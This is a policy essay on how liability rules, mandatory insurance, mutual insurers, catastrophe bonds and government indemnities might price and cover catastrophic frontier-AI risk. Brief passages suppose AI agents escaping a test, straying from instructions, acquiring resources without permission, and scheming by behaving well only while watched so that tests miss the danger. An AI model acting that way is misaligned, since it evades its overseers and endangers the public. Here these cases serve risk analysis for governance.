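Insurance does not always reduce harm. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that wider motor insurance led to more road deaths. Insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits do little to stop misconduct, according to research that Trout cites, and insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims mostly teach them how to avoid being sued. Pollution insurance seems to reduce large spills but sometimes increases routine small ones. Even the nuclear record is open to dispute, because the Three Mile Island plant had liability insurance when its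 reactor partly melted in 1979. Trout admits that it is hard to know how many such accidents would have happened without the insurers.

In the successful cases, the insurer measured something closely tied to the accident it insured against. An inspector can see how old a tank is, and a monitoring device can record how hard a driver brakes. It is much less clear what an inspector should measure in a frontier model.

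Trout would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, with high limits, ideally through a single specialist insurer that the developers might own together. He expects little benefit from a mandate that made many companies each buy about $100 million of cover against frequent small harms, with broad exclusions.

### The lessons of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff criticise it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to CSIS's summary of the study, insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage rather than on making customers secure. They set shallow security requirements, enforced them unevenly, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance the criminals.

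According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lawyers supplied by insurers after a breach sometimes kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report could have become evidence of negligence. This made a costly judgment less likely, but it also kept the company from learning how to prevent the next breach.

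An AI developer's insurer could have the same reason to keep an investigation quiet after agents escaped from a test. Ramakrishnan worries about lawsuits discouraging companies from looking for risks, and in this case the insurer would also profit from not knowing.

Trout answers that cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. Laws that require companies to report breaches left less to hide, so insurers put more effort into preventing breaches. He thinks strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would have a similar effect for AI because lawyers would have less to argue about. He agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers will not take on this preventive role without help from legislators.

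Both sides want better information about accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff would have regulators require standardised data on AI incidents, and Trout wants insurers to share such data. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes some way towards this by requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An insurance mandate seems almost to require a reporting duty, because without one a developer's insurer would also have a financial interest in keeping incidents quiet.

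Some uses of insurance could lead to even less reporting of safety problems. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could help enforce a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls, Hindustan Times reports. If a company's staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover its executives against lawsuits. This would give executives a reason to act on reports, but also to discourage staff from writing them.

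### Pricing without past losses

Insurers have no past AI catastrophes on which to base a premium. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any record of satellite losses existed, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. He thinks an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide coverage, not the exact probability of an accident.

Insurers' record on nuclear risk is encouraging. Trout writes that in the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government study at the time put it at once in 20,000. American plants had run for only a few hundred reactor years when the Three Mile Island accident happened. If the government's figure had been right, the chance of such an accident by then would have been only about 2 per cent. Trout judges that the insurers' estimate was within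 the right order of magnitude.

Insurers had not foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards many stopped covering terrorism or limited what they would pay. Trout concludes that insurers price uncertain dangers fairly well once they have thought of them, and badly when they haven't. A policy may cover harm from a cause the insurer didn't imagine, but the premium can't reflect that cause, so the developer gets no discount for guarding against it.

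AI also changes much faster than reactors do. The length of task that AI agents can finish without help doubles about every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, academics and researchers from AI companies. After collecting claims for a few years, an insurer would have data on systems that nobody used any more. The report recommends setting prices partly from tests in which experts attack a system before the insurer covers it. Such testing is easier for AI than for nuclear power, because an insurer can cheaply make a copy of an agent fail a thousand times but can't do that to a reactor.

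Weil proposes that insurers write one-year policies covering a developer's whole business. They would base the price on the computing power behind its models, its safety tests and the number of people it serves. They would reassess the price if the developer started a much larger training run, published a model's weights, or found abilities that earlier tests had missed.

Even a crude premium that rose only with the number of customers would have some effect. It would not reward better monitoring, but it would give a developer a reason to stop adding customers once the extra premium exceeded the extra profit. Negligence law provides only a weak incentive to limit growth in this way.

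Insurers charge more for a risk they are unsure of. Trout expects that, if they offered catastrophe cover at all today, they might charge more than 10 per cent of the policy limit each year. Cyber cover typically costs between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent. In the example, a 10 per cent rate on the $20 billion policy would mean a premium of $2 billion a year, while the expected payout is $20 million. Weil sees an advantage in this, because developers can lower their premiums by making their systems easier to evaluate.

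The arithmetic partly supports his argument. The $300 million precaution saves the developer $50 million on its own losses, so it is worth buying only if it also cuts the premium by $250 million, an eighth of $2 billion. An insurer that charges far too much can therefore give a stronger incentive than one that charges the right amount, provided that it rewards the right precautions.

The high price can also shut down a model that is worth running. The model does $1 billion of expected harm a year, so it is worth running if it produces $1.5 billion of benefits. But even a developer that earned the whole $1.5 billion would switch it off to avoid a $2 billion premium. Weil says that if a company has to slow down because it can't afford its premium, the system is working, but that is true only when the premium is close to the expected harm.

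A developer facing such a price would look for a way around it, such as buying cover from a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Google and Microsoft already use captives for some risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. Suppose the developer in the example moves $20 billion into a captive and buys its compulsory cover there. The parent now has $80 billion and the captive $20 billion, so after a catastrophe the victims still collect $100 billion in total. No outsider has inspected anything, and the precaution still saves the group $50 million.

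CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". Trout would bar developers from meeting a mandate through a captive that covers only its parent. A legislature could instead allow such captives but count toward the mandate only the risk they pass on to an unrelated insurer, because that insurer would have its own money at stake.

### The market in 2026

Insurers in 2026 are mostly trying to limit what they cover. More than 90 per cent of the AI risk they already bear comes from ordinary business policies that neither expressly include nor exclude it, according to the broker Aon, cited by Hindustan Times. Insurers did not charge for that risk when they sold the policies, and it is uncertain how courts will interpret them. In February, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against claims that its social media apps were addictive.

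Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional AI exclusions in January. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the two main forms, which insurers can attach to a business's general liability policy. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for claims involving generative AI, whether for bodily injury or for harms such as defamation in an advertisement. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for harms like defamation, so an injured customer could still collect. Many businesses will learn of the change only if they read the small print when they renew.

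CSIS reports that more than 60 groups of insurers have applied to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests by April. Approval doesn't mean that an insurer will use the exclusion, and AIG says it has no plans to. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed wording that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could leave a business without cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. The insurance broker Marsh has told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise its clients to look elsewhere.

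A few insurers sell policies written for AI, but the limits are low. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer, and Munich Re and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, up to $50 million. According to George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could. He told the Wall Street Journal that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

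Insurers hold back mainly because many losses might happen together. Trout and colleagues write that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business uses, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses from one mistake by an AI provider. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data on accidents and agree on standards.

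Gregory Allen argues in a CSIS report that the exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. He gives the example of Iranian oil in 2012, when American and European sanctions cut off the liability insurance that most ports require of tankers, and Iran's exports fell steeply without anyone boarding a ship. He also complains that insurers are withdrawing from AI without setting out precautions that would earn businesses cover.

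It is too early to tell whether this is happening. Spending by large businesses on frontier AI grew by over 300 per cent in 2025, before the Verisk forms took effect. In May 2026, insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that worries about whether AI is insurable will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted, since insurers are already paying some claims under existing policies. Ports also turn away uninsured tankers, whereas most businesses can use a chatbot without proving they are insured.

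Slower adoption might not be bad where the risk is high. A clinic that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to check the advice than one whose insurer will pay. But if the clinic has only $200,000 and the advice does $2 million of harm, the patient will have to seek the rest from the developer. The exclusions may lead to more claims against frontier developers, which can't buy enough cover either.

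### Causes that policies leave out

Mandatory insurance is cause-neutral only if the policy covers harm from every cause. Suppose the small developer with $300 million faces two separate risks, one from agents that stray from their instructions and one from criminal users. Each has a 1-in-500 chance per year of causing $5 billion of damage, and a separate $2 million precaution would halve each risk. If the compulsory policy covers only the agents, the precaution against them saves the developer $5 million, while the one against criminals saves it $300,000. The developer would therefore take only the precaution against the agents. A $2 trillion company would take both, because it would have to pay for the criminals' damage itself.

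Insurers have reasons to prefer such a policy. Trout notes that people can't insure against harm they do deliberately, and that "insurers will never replace the police". A developer can insure against carelessly helping a criminal, but the risk is hard to price because criminals change their methods to get around precautions. They also respond to insurance when it pays them, as some kidnappers and ransomware gangs do. Liability cover for a bioterrorist attack pays the victims, so it shouldn't tempt anyone to commit one. Cover that paid ransoms for stolen model weights, however, might tempt thieves.

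The same difficulty can arise with loss of control. Trout expects AI risks to involve less of this contest with an adversary than hacking does, except where systems scheme against their developers. An agent that behaves well only while watched would be as hard to insure against as a clever criminal, because the insurer's tests would miss the danger.

Ordinary policies already treat some causes differently. Trout writes that they are "all but guaranteed" to exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The war exclusion depends on who was responsible. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether the exclusion applied to losses of about $1.4 billion. Merck won on appeal, and the parties settled in 2024. If spies stole a model's weights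 and used them to shut down hospitals, the developer's insurer would probably argue that the war exclusion applied, but it couldn't argue this if the developer's own agents had caused the shutdown.

Some cyber policies cover damage by a "user", and CSIS warns that a policy that defines users as employees or contractors may not cover an AI agent acting on its own. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents. Its forms apply to ordinary business policies, but an insurer writing compulsory cover for a developer would probably want similar exceptions.

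A legislature could forbid exclusions based on cause, so that policies pay whether a criminal, an AI agent or a software fault caused the harm. Insurers might then charge much more or refuse to sell the policy. In the early days of nuclear power, private insurers refused to cover reactor operators until the government intervened.

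## Paying for losses above private insurance

Private insurers would offer nuclear reactor operators at most $60 million of cover, so in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more in federal money for each accident. For large reactors, amendments in 1975 began to replace the federal money with payments from the industry. Most people who propose ways to pay for an AI catastrophe start from this Act.

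### How the nuclear industry pays

The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country have to contribute, whoever caused it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, last raised the contribution for inflation in 2023. Owners now owe up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident, and pay at most about $25 million of it a year. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the industry's contribution can reach about $15 billion. (Trout and colleagues give about $13 billion, which is close to the total before 2023.)

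Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. The operator's insurer pays $500 million, and reactor owners pay the other $4.5 billion, about $47 million for each reactor, over two years. If the damage is $50 billion, the insurer and the owners together pay about $15.5 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that the Act caps liability at that total, which is the most insurance available to the industry. For the rest, the Act only commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as paying.

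The operator's cover also pays claims against anyone else who is responsible, such as the maker of a faulty valve, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. It is nearly cause-neutral because it covers sabotage as well as malfunction, though not acts of war. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident, and the reactor owners have never had to contribute.

The Act gives an operator little direct reason to be careful. Once damage passes $500 million, the operator whose reactor failed owes no more per reactor than any other operator. The fees that operators used to pay for federal cover depended only on a reactor's size. At $30 a year per megawatt of heat, the owner of a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year, however well the owner ran it.

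Pressure from other companies probably did more. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has experts from each company inspect the others' plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion article by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits it with making plants safer and more profitable. The writer is not neutral, but *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that outside researchers also found the institute very effective. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

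Trout attributes this success to peer pressure, the industry's shared reputation, and a constant threat of stricter regulation. The Los Angeles Times writer doubts that the American government can still make that threat credible. AI companies would also hesitate to lend their best engineers to inspect a rival, although the writer thinks enough other experts care about safety to staff an inspection body.

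### Five proposals for AI

| Proposal | Who pays above ordinary insurance | When they put up the money |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strict liability | A pool of insurers, up to a legal cap | After the accident, from premiums and reserves |
| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers | After the accident |
| Mutual insurer | A fund that the developers own | Partly before, and perhaps more afterwards |
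| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Before |
| State indemnity | The government | After the accident, in return for fees paid before |

The developer in the earlier example, with $100 billion and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, refuses the $300 million precaution because it saves only $50 million a year. The precaution would be worth buying only if the developer expected to bear at least $600 billion of the loss. Suppose there are five such developers.

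### Strict liability up to a cap

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* follows the nuclear model most closely. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. The law might define these by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as biological weapons), or what the event damaged (such as a power grid). A list of threats would have the same weakness as the hacking bill. A threshold based only on losses would avoid that weakness but miss events that nearly caused a catastrophe.

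Three Mile Island shows why it matters whether a definition covers near-catastrophes. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators give up most of their legal defences only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 1980 that Three Mile Island was not one. The accident would presumably count under Trout's definition. But victims of a near-catastrophe would still recover only for the harm they suffered. If AI agents broke out of a test and did $20 million of damage, the developer would owe $20 million and nothing more for the harm that might have happened.

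Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not the hospital that used its model or the cloud company that ran it. Insurers could then commit more money to the developer, because they would not also have to hold reserves for claims against its customers over the same disaster. A careless customer might escape liability, but Trout and colleagues note that exclusive liability usually limits only whom victims can sue, and that the developer can still try to recover what it paid from others.

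The developer would have to insure up to the cap, which Trout would set well above what the developer could pay itself. He suggests that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers less active but not more careful. In the example, a $200 billion cap means the developer covers $100 billion itself and insures the other $100 billion. The precaution would save it $50 million on its own losses and $50 million on its premium, which together are a third of the precaution's cost. The developer would not take the precaution until the cap reached $600 billion, so Trout's claim holds only if no useful precautions that expensive remain. Less activity can also be the right result. The model that earns $400 million a year and does $1 billion of expected harm ought to be switched off, but a developer with a $200 billion cap would keep running it because it expects to pay only $200 million a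 year.

Trout puts the private market's limit at about $20 billion, so insurers couldn't supply $100 billion of coverage for one developer. He expects them to pool their money, as they do for nuclear reactors, which would leave one insurer with a near-monopoly. The law could control that insurer's prices or let developers insure themselves through a company they own together.

### Making competitors pay

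*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay for all the harm it is liable for, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. Friedman takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

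In the example, the responsible developer pays its $100 billion and the other four owe the remaining $900 billion. Those four have only $400 billion between them, so victims collect $500 billion, five times what they would have got otherwise. But the developer deciding whether to buy the precaution has only its own $100 billion to lose, so the precaution still saves it $50 million a year.

The precaution also saves each of the other four developers $50 million, so together they would be willing to pay up to $200 million for it. The total saving is $250 million, which is $50 million less than the precaution costs. With seven developers, the total saving would be $350 million and a deal would be possible. The six others could each contribute about $42 million and still gain, though each would prefer the other five to pay. The others influence the developer only if they act, for example by contributing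 to the cost, sending inspectors or refusing to do business with it.

The proposal looks much better if one of the other developers is rich. A company worth $2 trillion could cover the whole $900 billion. It would save $450 million a year if the smaller developer took the precaution, so it could pay the entire $300 million for it and still gain. Shared liability therefore works best when a small, careless developer has very large competitors, as is roughly the case in the current market.

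Charging riskier developers more adds less incentive than it seems to. After the $1 trillion catastrophe, all five developers lose everything, so the formula matters only for smaller disasters. If one developer causes $180 billion of harm, the other four owe $80 billion, or $20 billion each. If one of the four had half the risk score of the others, it would owe about $11.4 billion. With a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of such a disaster at each of its four competitors, the lower score would save it about $34 million a year on average. But computing power, model size and revenue do not measure how closely a developer watches its agents. A formula based on them rewards developers for being small, much as the old nuclear fees rewarded small reactors.

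Friedman expects the rule to change behaviour mainly by giving developers a reason to share safety tools. A method for detecting deceptive behaviour in a model is hard to profit from because rivals can copy it. But a developer that has to pay for its rivals' disasters benefits when they use the method.

A developer might take more risk because others will share its losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has lost everything. If they started paying at $50 billion, the precaution would save that company only $25 million. But he is not sure the company should always have to lose everything first, because it might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its staff and models. He suggests that the others' payments could instead be loans that the company must repay.

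The scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold a developer liable for a criminal's use of its model, its competitors will seldom have to pay for such crimes and will have little reason to press the developer to prevent them.

### An insurer owned by the developers

Friedman expects that developers facing each other's bills would insure each other, as many large American law firms do. Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose such mutual insurance in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. In Lawfare, they argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped, and that most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation. A mutual insurer, with its members' money at risk, would enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and pool their spending on safety research.

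A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders and doesn't need to make a profit for anyone else. Trout and colleagues cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which nuclear utilities own and which requires its members to join the institute that inspects their plants. They think an AI mutual should work with ordinary insurers and use their expertise, but not expect them to provide most of the money. In his article on regulation by insurance, Trout doubts that a specialist insurer of this kind would form unless the law required developers to have catastrophe cover.

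A mutual can charge each member for the risk it creates for the others. Suppose each developer in the example pledges $25 billion towards any other member's catastrophe, so each has $100 billion of cover beyond its own assets. The expected cost of covering one member is $100 million a year. If the mutual charges that amount and halves it for a member that takes the precaution, the member saves $50 million a year on its premium and $50 million a year in its own expected losses. This gives it a financial reason to take the precaution without the other members having to persuade it.

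If all five pledged everything they owned, each would have $400 billion of cover and the precaution would save $250 million. That is the same total as under shared residual liability, but all of it now goes to the developer that makes the decision. It is still $50 million less than the precaution costs. The members could make the precaution a condition of cover, but each would be voting to spend $300 million to save $250 million, so they would probably vote against it, although the public would gain.

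Pooled research could make the precaution worthwhile for each member. Suppose $500 million of research would cut the cost of the precaution to $200 million a year. Each member would then gain $50 million a year by taking it. A developer that funded the research alone would need ten years to recover the cost, and its rivals would get the method free. Five developers sharing the cost would pay $100 million each and recover it in two years.

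### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond transfers a risk, usually of a hurricane or earthquake, from an insurer to investors. Reti and Weil propose one for frontier AI developers in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). The developer would set up a separate company to issue the bond, which would put the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined AI disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards paying for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise they would get their money back when the bond ended.

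Part of the bond's coupon would depend on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of each developer's safety practices, so a developer with a worse score would pay more. Developers would have to publish safety measurements and accept outside audits, because few investors would buy the bond otherwise. The investors would have their own money at stake, unlike an auditor paid by the developer.

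Coupons on catastrophe bonds are several times the expected loss, especially for unfamiliar risks. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 per cent a year and a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide between $350 million and $500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within some years.

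These sums are tiny compared with a $1 trillion catastrophe. Even if the precaution cut a developer's coupon to zero, the developer would save only $10 million towards a $300 million cost. Because the coupon is high, each dollar of cover gives a stronger incentive than a fairly priced policy would. If the index halved a 12 per cent coupon for a developer that took the precaution, a bond of about $4.2 billion would save it the missing $250 million. But all five developers would need a bond that size, and the total would be four times the largest market that Reti and Weil foresee.

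Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the catastrophe bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers had assumed. Trout and colleagues are more sceptical of the price as a signal, since investors know much less than the developers and somebody would still have to measure the risk. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance. Investors may also stay away because an AI disaster would probably push down technology shares just as the bondholders lost their money, whereas a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

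The event that triggers payment also determines which causes of harm the bond covers. A court award is an accurate trigger, but victims could wait years for the money. A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring resources above some limit without permission, would release the money quickly but would not cover an attack by a terrorist who used a chatbot. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid arguments about which company was to blame, but would weaken each company's incentive to prevent harm. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside after a measurable failure and paying it out once a court finds the developer liable.

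### A compulsory government indemnity

The other proposals don't charge developers for most of the $1 trillion loss because private companies don't have enough money to cover it. In his paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes that the government promise to cover the loss and charge developers for the promise. Every developer above a computing threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the probability of each disaster in a regular survey.

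In the example, the government would take on the $900 billion that the developer can't pay, at an expected cost of $900 million a year. If the fee equals that cost and falls by half when the developer takes the precaution, the developer saves $450 million on the fee and $50 million on its own expected losses. This total of $500 million equals the public's saving, so the developer buys the precaution. Any fee above $500 million would be enough, so the experts could underestimate the risk by more than 40 per cent without changing the decision.

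**How the survey rewards honesty.** Nobody can pay the experts for being right about a disaster that may never happen. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec of MIT published in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score has two parts:

- **Information score:** the logarithm of the actual share who gave the expert's answer, divided by the average share that respondents predicted for it. (Prelec uses the geometric average.) Answers that turn out to be more common than people expected earn points.
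- **Prediction score:** for each possible answer, the actual share times the logarithm of the expert's predicted share divided by the actual share, added together. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less.

Suppose 100 experts say whether a planned model has at least a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Forty say yes, but on average the experts predicted that 25 per cent would. Each expert who said yes gets an information score of ln(40 ÷ 25), or about 0.47. Each of the 60 who said no gets ln(60 ÷ 75), or about −0.22, because the average prediction for no was 75 per cent. An expert who predicted 20 per cent yes and 80 per cent no also loses about 0.10 for the poor prediction.

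This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high assumes that some colleagues have seen the same evidence, so she expects more yes answers than a sceptic does. The sceptics' predictions pull the average down, so she expects yes to be more common than the average prediction, and therefore to score best. A sceptic reasons the same way about no. The argument works only if each expert thinks most of the others are answering honestly, which is why Trout wants independent experts to far outnumber developers.

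The method rewards honest answers, whether or not they are correct, so if the whole field has overlooked a danger, honest experts will set the fee too low. Trout says the available studies support the method but that it needs more testing.

A developer has a reason to understate the risk, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. If 100 experts' answers count equally and the developer is one of them, reporting no risk would cut a $900 million fee by about 1 per cent, or $9 million. A reward for honesty would have to be worth more than that to the developer, and offering such rewards to all 100 experts could use up about as much money as the fee brings in.

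Trout's alternative is to leave out a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The developer then cannot lower its own fee by understating the risk, but it can raise its competitors' fees by overstating it. Developers could also agree to understate each other's risks, so Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. He would also ban participants from running their own expert surveys just before the official one, because the scoring relies on people predicting answers from their own knowledge.

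Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, the number of operations used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Such a fee doesn't fall when a developer takes more precautions, a problem he criticises in the nuclear fees. If a developer monitors its agents more closely, its effective compute doesn't change, so its fee stays at $900 million and the precaution again saves it only $50 million. He also refers to individual fees and expects developers to learn from the survey questions which risks they must reduce. For that to work, the survey would have to ask experts about each developer's precautions, and the experts would have to know enough to answer.

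Charging for each training run raises a similar difficulty, because much of the risk depends on later decisions, such as how many agents to run and how long to let them work alone. A yearly charge on models in use would account for those decisions better.

Trout would use some of the revenue to top up developers' voluntary contributions to safety research, under a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several companies want, but it also gives a company a reason to split its contribution among several names.

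### Fees in advance or damages after a near-miss

The annual fee and the near-miss award are both meant to charge the developer for the same $900 billion of uncollectable harm. If near-misses happen once a century, the award has to be $90 billion, while the fee is $900 million a year. A company can budget for the fee and pay it without coming close to bankruptcy.

The fee also works when a catastrophe comes without warning. If near-misses were as rare as catastrophes, the precaution would save the developer only $100 million a year under near-miss awards, but still $500 million under a fee that reflected the precaution. The fee is therefore closer to cause-neutral than near-miss damages, which undercharge for bioterrorism. Experts can estimate the probability of bioterrorism as readily as that of runaway agents, but the agency has to ask them about it, and a danger missing from the survey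 adds nothing to the fee.

A developer would still have some reason to hide accidents. If reporting a near-miss led the experts to double their estimate, the fee would rise by $900 million a year. Avoiding that increase is a strong temptation, but a much weaker one than avoiding a $90 billion award.

Near-miss damages also have advantages over a fee. A jury sees an actual failure and the company's internal documents, while a survey respondent may have seen neither. Courts need a risk estimate only for developers that have had an accident, but a fee requires one for every training run. A victim can ask for near-miss damages in an ordinary lawsuit, though probably without success, whereas a fee needs legislation. A government that did set a fee would have to subtract it from any near-miss award, or the developer would pay twice for the same risk.

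### Companies that insure each other

The proposals that make developers responsible for each other require close cooperation among competitors. The developers would learn about each other's accidents and perhaps each other's release plans. They could use safety standards to shut out a smaller company, or agree to release models more slowly and charge more. A $2 trillion company that is liable for a small competitor's disasters could reduce its exposure by helping the competitor or by driving it out of business.

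Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive antitrust law, because courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. He would still write an exemption into the statute, an idea that Senator Hawley opposes. A narrow exemption might let developers share safety tests, accident reports and insurance, but not agree on prices or release dates.

Several developers could also fail at the same time, because AI companies hire from the same small group of researchers and use similar training methods. This is less of a problem with nuclear reactors, which rarely melt down for the same reason in the same month. If one newly discovered technique removed the safeguards from two of the five developers' models, there might be only $500 billion to pay for two $1 trillion catastrophes.

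A catastrophe caused by one developer could also reduce what the others can pay. If it halved the value of the other four, victims would collect $300 billion instead of $500 billion. The nuclear scheme reduces this problem by spreading payments over several years. Catastrophe bonds avoid it because the money is already in safe assets, but very little money is available this way.

### Public money and risky companies

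Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have called for the federal government to provide a liability backstop. If companies pay nothing in advance for it, the backstop might make the safest ones less careful. Suppose the government paid for all harm above $20 billion. The precaution would then save the $100 billion developer $10 million a year instead of $50 million, but that developer would not have bought it anyway. Without the backstop, a $2 trillion company would have bought the precaution, because it stood to lose the whole $1 trillion and would save $500 million a year. With the backstop, it would also save only $10 million a year, and would drop the precaution.

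A backstop that paid only after a company had lost everything would not directly weaken this incentive. It could still help a risky developer grow, since customers and suppliers would feel safer dealing with a company whose worst liabilities the government had agreed to pay.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 is the nearest American example. When insurers retreated from terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, major building projects stopped because banks would not lend without it. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, with deaths and damaged property making up well under half. They blame most of the rest on fear and think the insurers' retreat made it worse. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. The Treasury pays 80 per cent of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to $100 billion a year for the whole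 industry. Insurers pay nothing in advance, but the Treasury can later recover some of the money through surcharges on policyholders.

Trout and colleagues call this programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has generated moral hazard. By contrast, they say Price-Anderson has made the government a modest profit. But estimates of its hidden subsidy vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, and in 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected a mistake in the calculation, which reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. Economists had decades of reactor data for these estimates, and far less is known about frontier AI.

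The best argument for a formal backstop is that the government already provides an informal one. It would almost certainly help victims after a $1 trillion disaster and might rescue the company too. Trout and colleagues argue that if the government committed in advance, it could demand fees, security measures and disclosure in return. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of what models can do. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes a version with compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against the worst losses. His pool would cover recurring, smaller losses. That seems backwards for rich developers, who already have good reason to prevent accidents they can pay for.

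Charging the $2 trillion company a fair price would restore the incentive that a free backstop weakens. Suppose the government covered the $980 billion above $20 billion for $980 million a year, and halved that fee if the company took the precaution. The company would then save $490 million on the fee and $10 million on its own expected losses, which gives it the same incentive as having no backstop. In a MATS project listing for a research fellowship, Cristian Trout calls risk-based premiums "the critical challenge" in making a good backstop.

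Politicians may not keep the price fair. In 2012 Congress ordered the federal flood insurance programme to charge homeowners premiums that reflected their risk. Many owners complained, and in 2014 Congress reversed or slowed many of the increases. In 2017 it cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt. A handful of frontier developers would be easier to charge than millions of homeowners, but they would have more money for lobbying. A survey of experts would protect only part of the calculation from political pressure, because officials would still choose the questions and the experts and decide how to value the damage.

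Outside estimates would make a distorted fee easier to spot. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If insurers priced a scenario at $2 billion a year and the official fee was $50 million, Congress could ask about the difference. Trout also proposes an expiry date for the programme, so that lawmakers would have to reconsider it.

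### Extinction

No insurer, competitor or bondholder can compensate anyone after human extinction, and Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against it too. Residual liability, mutual insurance and bonds therefore add almost nothing to a developer's reasons for avoiding it. A fee could still add to them, because the developer pays it beforehand. For this risk the fee is a tax, since it buys no cover. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction would add $8 billion to the fee.

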